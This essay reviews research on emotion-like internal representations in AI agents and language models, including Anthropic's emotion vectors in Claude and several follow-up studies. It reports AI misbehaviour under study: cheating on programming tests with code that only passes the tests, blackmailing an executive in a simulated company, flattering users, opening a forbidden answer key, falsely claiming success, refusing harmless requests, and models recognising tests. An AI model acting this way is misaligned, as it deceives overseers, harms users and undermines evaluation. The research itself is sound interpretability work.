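| Language models | Usually only points in a text | Yes, by testing copies | Human writing, later training or both |

### Readable code and binding contracts

People need visible emotions partly because others can't inspect their thoughts. Software can solve commitment problems in other ways. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With Frank's payoffs, two copies of this program earn 4 points each. A player who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 2, so neither player gains by switching.

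The rule is brittle because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another simulation, but eventually a simulated program cooperates outright and the rest copy it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time.

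An agent built on a neural network is harder to read because its code consists largely of billions of numbers, and inspecting them doesn't reveal whether it will keep a promise. Another agent could run a copy, as in Oesterheld's scheme, but companies rarely hand over their models, and an agent that could tell a trial from the real game might cooperate only in the trial. The other agent also has to be sure that the program it inspected is the one that will act. Otherwise, a defector can show an honest program's code and run different code, just as a mimic can fake an honest person's expressions.

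With a binding contract, partners don't need to judge whether they can trust each other. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward before they played. This helped the agents cooperate in games including versions of *Harvest* and *Cleanup*. Suppose Frank's partners sign a contract under which anyone who cheats gives the other 3 points. Cheating a cooperator now yields 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from cooperating. Cooperating with a cheat yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 2 from cheating too. Each partner should therefore cooperate whatever the other does. In contrast, 3 points' worth of guilt only made them willing to cooperate with someone they trusted.

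A contract can also replace anger. In an example from *Explaining Tastes*, Abdul signs an agreement to give 20 units to a cause he opposes if he ever offers his partner Benjamin more than 1. Benjamin has no reason to hold out for a better deal, because he knows the penalty deters Abdul from offering one. Abdul gets the deal that a man with a fearsome temper might get, without getting angry.

Contracts work only when someone can detect cheating and enforce the penalty. Frank was most interested in cheating that nobody else would discover, which guilt can still deter because the cheat knows about it. So if anything like guilt developed in artificial agents, it would most likely do so among those that can hide their actions, can't inspect one another's code, and can choose partners by signs that are hard to fake. Researchers could train one population under those conditions and another with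 enforceable contracts. If an internal state that both reduced cheating and was visible to other agents appeared only in the first population, that would be good evidence that the commitment problem had produced it.

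## Emotion representations in language models

An agent trained purely by reward could acquire something like guilt only from the problems it meets, but a language model can also learn from human writing. For example, a furious customer writes a different email from a mildly disappointed one, so a model predicts the next line better if it represents the customer's mood.

Developers then train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, much as a method actor does with a role. So if an assistant starts to act like a desperate person after failing at a task, the first explanation to consider is that it learned from human writing how desperate people act. We would need further evidence to show that the task itself shaped the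 behaviour.

### Finding the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, covering 171 emotions and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each combination. The topics were mostly domestic, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

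The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer, or stage of processing. They ignored the start of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activity in its stories − average activity across all emotions

If "afraid" stories averaged (3, 1) on two of those numbers and all the stories together averaged (1, 1), the "afraid" vector would be (2, 0). The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. They could then measure how strongly the model represented an emotion at any point in a text by checking how closely the model's activity lined up with that emotion's vector.

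They could also *steer* the model by adding a vector while it ran:

steered activity = normal activity + strength × vector

A strength of 0.05 makes the addition a twentieth of the size of the model's typical activity, and a negative strength suppresses the emotion.

### A dose of Tylenol

A vector built from stories might respond only to emotional wording. To test this, the researchers wrote messages that were identical except for one number. In one example, a user reports taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

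In another message, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user sounded equally cheerful in both cases, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. The difference appeared only in the later layers, once the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. This resembles an appraisal, but a model could also learn from human writing that overdoses frighten people.

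The vectors are arranged much as people arrange emotions. They differ most along a direction that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, which accounts for 26% of the variation. Another direction, which accounts for 15%, separates intense emotions from quiet ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the model's arrangement correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness (valence) and 0.66 for intensity (arousal).

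Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and a replication shows why. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had learned only to predict text. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but the arousal result held only with all 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was already present in the model's representations of single words, before it had processed any context, with a correlation of 0.48 for valence.

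The match with human ratings is therefore weak evidence of what the vectors do, since a list of words that people use in similar ways would show some of the same structure. It does support the idea that the structure was inherited from human writing, because Hollowell's model had not been trained as an assistant. The result is also fairly general. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same organisation by valence and arousal, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) finds it in three models from the Llama and Qwen families.

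### Steering preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They used these choices to score each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

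They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one activity over another half the time, it would choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most with preference before steering also tended to change it most, with a correlation of 0.85.

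This is good evidence that the vectors are more than a by-product of reading. But the researchers added the vector to the words that described the activity, so they may have changed what the activity seemed to involve. The added vectors were also very large, at half the size of the model's typical activations.

### Desperation and cheating

Much smaller additions changed how often the model cheated. In one programming task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the Python language can manage. The tests happened to use evenly spaced numbers, whose total a simple formula gives at once:

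total = how many numbers ÷ 2 × (first number + last number)

Claude's cheating program checked only some of the numbers, such as the first ten, and used the formula if those were evenly spaced. It passed the tests but would give a wrong total for a long list whose spacing changed later. Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering, always with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, and never at −0.05. Across seven impossible programming tasks, increasing the vector's strength from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector lowered the rate.

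Results were similar in the simulated company where Claude could blackmail an executive. Strengthening the "desperate" representation alone raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and suppressing "calm" alone raised it to 66%. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

The other emotions tested did not simply act as good or bad moods. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased it, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the executive's affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. A model that had learned how angry, sad and nervous people behave could produce this pattern, but a single scale from bad to good could not.

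*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* offers a simpler account of some steering effects, one that doesn't require emotion to control behavior. Words that models use when they refuse a request tend to be unpleasant and low in intensity, so adding a vector for those qualities makes the words more likely, and refusals follow. This account fits refusals well because a few opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. It fits the programming task less well, since the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more even though its written reasoning showed no visible sign of emotion.

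Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors generally made Claude more likely to flatter users, and suppressing them made it harsher. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with a strong "loving" vector it encouraged the belief and called it a gift.

### When the vectors become active unprompted

Steering shows what a vector can do, but it also matters when the vector becomes active without steering. In one run of the list-adding task, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and dropped once the cheat had passed the tests. It also became active late in a long programming session, when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget.

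Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. *Emotion Probes* summarises the measurements in the card for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Measured desperation again rose through repeated failure and fell when the model settled on a shortcut. The model's preferred tasks were associated more with intense emotions, such as awe, than with pleasant ones, unlike in Sonnet 4.5. For the later Claude Mythos 5, the readings showed more happiness when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team, so a reading from one conversation is a poor guide to how the model is "doing" in general.

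Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. The later version had more activity in vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and less in "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version wrote that it was flattered, while the later one wrote that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

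Training changed the vectors' activity in much the same way for neutral questions as for upsetting ones, with a correlation of 0.90. That looks more like an overall change in the assistant's tone than tuning to particular problems, such as making "calm" more active where careful work earned reward. One would expect an overall change if developers had discouraged both gushing and hostility.

### No lasting mood

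The vectors track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and they may stop doing so when the story ends. When a user writes excitedly and Claude answers soberly, the vectors' activity changes between the two messages.

The researchers found one set of representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. Both sets worked equally well when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two invented people, so none of the vectors is specific to the assistant. For a person, in contrast, being afraid is different from knowing that a film character is afraid.

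Sofroniew and colleagues then searched for a lasting state directly. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker felt one of 15 emotions but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kind, the classifier was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the invented dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting state exists, the model stores it in a more complicated form or reconstructs it from the text when needed.

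Animals can't rely on such a record. After the shadow of a paddle has passed, nothing in a fly's surroundings shows that it was there, so the fly's wariness has to persist internally. A language model's *attention mechanism* lets each step of processing draw on all the preceding text. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore question whether persistence is a fair requirement for language models. They did find that earlier context affects later activations. When a user said their marriage had been going badly, a later sentence about an anniversary party activated the "happy" representation less than it did when the marriage was going well.

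This defence is reasonable, because an analogue needs to serve the function of an emotion but can do so by a different mechanism. But that function includes staying wary after the danger has gone, and an experimenter could test for this by deleting the threatening passage from the text. If the model then behaved as though nothing had happened, its wariness had depended entirely on having that passage in the text. Software that summarises long conversations provides a natural version of this experiment, since a summary might keep the facts of a setback and drop the anguished sentences around it.

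### When a model keeps failing

After repeated failure, some models write as if they were in distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared models from several developers by giving them number puzzles that had no solution and rejecting their answers to ordinary requests. Google's Gemma models often talked to themselves about struggling and taking a deep breath. Gemini, also from Google, was less emotional but called its own mistakes "inexcusable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally wrote "ugh", and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo stayed almost entirely technical.

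Such large differences between models would be surprising if any capable agent developed distress in response to failure, but less so if distress depended on the writing style each developer had encouraged. Soligo and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training removed Gemma's frustration. However, the composed cheating in the programming task shows that a model can represent desperation without expressing it, so calm text doesn't rule out an inner change.

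In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured internal activity and behaviour as well as tone. They put Gemma 3 27B through four kinds of difficult conversation and paired each with a control that had the same task and number of turns. Another language model scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10.

| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in the control |
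|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A critic who keeps changing the demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A distressed user in a crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The rejections also made Gemma more likely to misbehave in new scenarios, where it could, for example, open a forbidden answer key or claim to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted which conversations would end in misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the text did not.

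Several findings count against calling this a single state like frustration in an animal. The most distressing conversation differed from one measure to another, and one internal measure of frustration hardly changed on the puzzles that produced the most frustrated text. *AI Wellbeing* reports that different measures of how well a model is doing agree more in larger models, so Gemma's size could partly explain the disagreement. Steering Gemma towards desperation also did not increase its misbehaviour, although the steering additions were small.

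The timing is more informative. Gemma's visible frustration built up turn by turn, then fell almost to zero as soon as the user said something neutral, even though the rejections were still in the text. Only Gemma's answers to a mood questionnaire stayed worse. Amsel's rats, in contrast, still ran faster in the next alley after leaving the empty box.

The study also bears on Sloman's question of whether such a state helps. Gemma doesn't seem to need frustration to fix errors, and its ability to fix them seems to depend on practice. Training it on a cheerful character lowered its frustration but made it worse at noticing and repairing errors. Training it on its own calmly worded solutions also made its repairs worse, unless the training included examples of finding and fixing a mistake. With those examples, its frustration fell and its repairs improved slightly.

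Models can also express distress when they haven't failed at anything. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports that Gemini, when asked about its past, compared its training to a childhood with strict parents and said it had learned to fear mistakes. No prompt had described it as anxious or traumatised. But people have written many accounts of anxious adults who grew up in strict homes, and questions about someone's past invite that kind of story, so Gemini's answers are weak evidence about what training did to it.

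### A pain vector that isn't about pain

The name researchers give a direction inside a network can mislead, just as a variable name in a program can. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg identified a direction that became active when users insulted or dismissed a model, and called it pain. Steering with it made models choose options that harmed users, other models or themselves. In 75% of trials, a steered model chose a button whose only effect was harm. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without, so the steering hadn't simply broken it.

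Pain normally makes an animal seek relief. When the researchers added a promise of pain relief to the harmful button, the steered model pressed it less often, 55% of the time. Without steering, the model never pressed the purely harmful button in 560 choices after conversations in which users mistreated it, although the direction was active. The natural state was either too weak to make the model press the button or different from the state that steering produced.

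*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) then tested what a model writes when steered with the direction, by having it complete sentences beginning "I feel". None of the 160 completions, collected under this direction or others, contained a word for physical pain. With the strongest steering along this direction, all ten completions contained words such as "guilty", "stupid" or "worthless". Leaving aside the direction's name, the best description so far is that it makes a model's writing self-critical and, when strong enough, makes the model destructive.

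### Imitation or control?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report on assessing AI consciousness, considers whether Claude's vectors could be a case of convergence. A flexible agent has to notice when its approach is failing or the stakes have risen, and change how it works. In animals, emotions do this by summarising the situation in a signal that affects many processes at once. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors might do the same for a model that works on long tasks. This argument concerns function, so it applies whether or not the model is conscious.

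Chandaria and colleagues also set out the case against counting the vectors as analogues of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors using stories about people, and the same vectors represent the emotions of characters, users and the assistant, as one would expect in a system trained to reproduce the products of human psychology. Chandaria and colleagues argue that imitation predicts that the vectors will exist and have fitting labels, but not that they will reorganise how the model works on a task. They regard the steering results as suggestive evidence of such reorganisation and leave the question open.

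However, imitation can explain more than they allow. Novels and news reports describe desperate people who cut corners, so a model that imitates them well should cut corners when its "desperate" vector is active. A change in behaviour that human writing describes therefore can't separate the explanations. To separate them, we need a case where the useful response differs from the human one. For example, an agent that can retry a task without limit has no use for panic after its tenth failure, but a character in a story would probably be frantic by then.

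Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors are concepts without the corresponding states. One of their arguments is that human emotions vary, and brain scans show no consistent pattern for fear across people and occasions, so a single, consistent "afraid" vector looks to them like knowledge of what the word means. The method weakens this argument, because Sofroniew and colleagues computed each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories for that emotion, which gives one vector however much the individual cases differ.

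Their other argument, that the vectors don't reorganise the model's processing as fear does in people, is stronger. They say that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of computations whatever it represents, so an emotion vector influences the output as any other feature of the text would. They don't think emotion requires a body or feelings. In their view, a crowd facing a common threat can show collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

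A model's layers run in a fixed order, but the weight its attention mechanism gives to each earlier word depends on the text. Researchers could therefore measure whether an active "afraid" vector concentrates that weight on words about the threat, and whether the model reasons more briefly before it acts. If both changes occurred and lasted for the rest of a task, they would be the kind of evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

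Zare accepts that the model has functional emotions in a limited sense but thinks it lacks three things that a stable emotional character needs. It has nothing at stake, since a flat battery stops a robot, but a model can write that a battery is low and then ignore or contradict that in the next sentence. It has no history of its own, since it can read a saved transcript without changing its expectations or commitments. And it has no lasting self to which a past wrong could belong, whereas shame requires an agent that has done something and will have to live with it.

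These conditions help determine whether we could call a model brave or resentful, but an analogue of fear requires less. A fly that avoids food after a shadow, for example, presumably has no view of its own life. Zare's first condition is more relevant here, and it resembles Man and Damasio's argument for vulnerable robots. Zare also concedes that a model trained on human text may have inherited the relations among emotions without having any emotions itself. She would count it as better evidence if a state tracked the system's own history and human emotion concepts didn't fully explain it.

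Some vectors may also have taken on functions that no human emotion has. In records of Claude's training, "hysterical" was active when the model repeatedly counted the words in an image and kept announcing its final answer. "Panicked" was active when a program's interface got stuck or two figures in a document didn't match. A person who saw a total of 20 customers where there should be 21 might be mildly annoyed, but would hardly panic. The vector may have come to mean something like "the information conflicts and I can't finish", and "panicked" may just be the closest of the 171 words the researchers had chosen. If so, human psychology would be a poor guide to what the model does next.

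### Separating the explanations

Since most of the present evidence fits both imitation and control, researchers need experiments in which the two lead to different results.

| Experiment | If the vectors are only inherited concepts | If they have become part of how the agent controls itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalise a model in a game with no emotional content | They respond only when the text resembles a human setback | They follow the model's own results and change how it plays or learns |
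| Train a model on text without emotion, then on difficult tasks | No emotion-like state appears | A state appears that grows with failure and makes the model change its approach |
| Follow the vectors through long training by reward | They stay tied to what would upset a person | They move to situations where the change in behaviour earns reward |

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models by reward in a maze described in neutral terms. They compared the models' activity on rewarded and penalised routes and used the difference as a "punishment" vector. This vector pointed in a similar direction to the vectors for negative emotions. On tasks unrelated to the maze, it made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively.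 Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering also affected the models' confidence, how often they went back over their reasoning, and whether they refused harmless requests.

Nothing in the maze described an emotion, so consequences induced this state, and the trained models did more than continue an emotional text. But the direction existed before the maze training. Reward seems to have connected the model's own results to a representation of things going badly that it had inherited from human writing. This mixture of the two explanations could be the usual case. As with the yoked copies of a language model that learned at different speeds, researchers would still have to find out what the change does for the agent. They could block the direction during training and test whether the model learns the maze more slowly.

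A model trained on text without emotion would be a cleaner test, but the text would be hard to prepare. Deleting emotion words wouldn't be enough, since the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used conveyed emotions without naming them. Researchers would have to remove most fiction, most conversation and many news reports, and keep text such as manuals, mathematics and computer code. They also couldn't use stories to find emotion vectors, because the model wouldn't understand the stories. They would have to search by function, looking for a state that builds up over failed attempts, spreads to unrelated tasks and makes the model try something different. Comparing the model with an ordinary one on the same tasks would show how much human writing adds.

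Following the vectors through training is more practical, because developers already save copies of their models at intervals. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an early result from Berg and Kaiser, who studied OLMo-2-32B. After the model had learned to predict text, it had a representation of good and bad, but this barely affected its choices until later training on examples of better and worse answers. So a model can have an emotion-like representation before that representation has much effect, and later training can give it a function.

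That training used people's or other models' preferences between answers, which might favour human-like choices. A long course of programming tasks that rewarded only working code would avoid this problem. After each stage, researchers could measure how active the "desperate" vector is when a test fails, and how much steering with it changes the chance that the next attempt succeeds. A vector inherited from human writing should gradually stop affecting the work if it has no use. If it instead became active mainly when a change of approach would succeed, and suppressing it made the model keep repeating failed attempts, the tasks would have given it a function that human writing alone doesn't explain.
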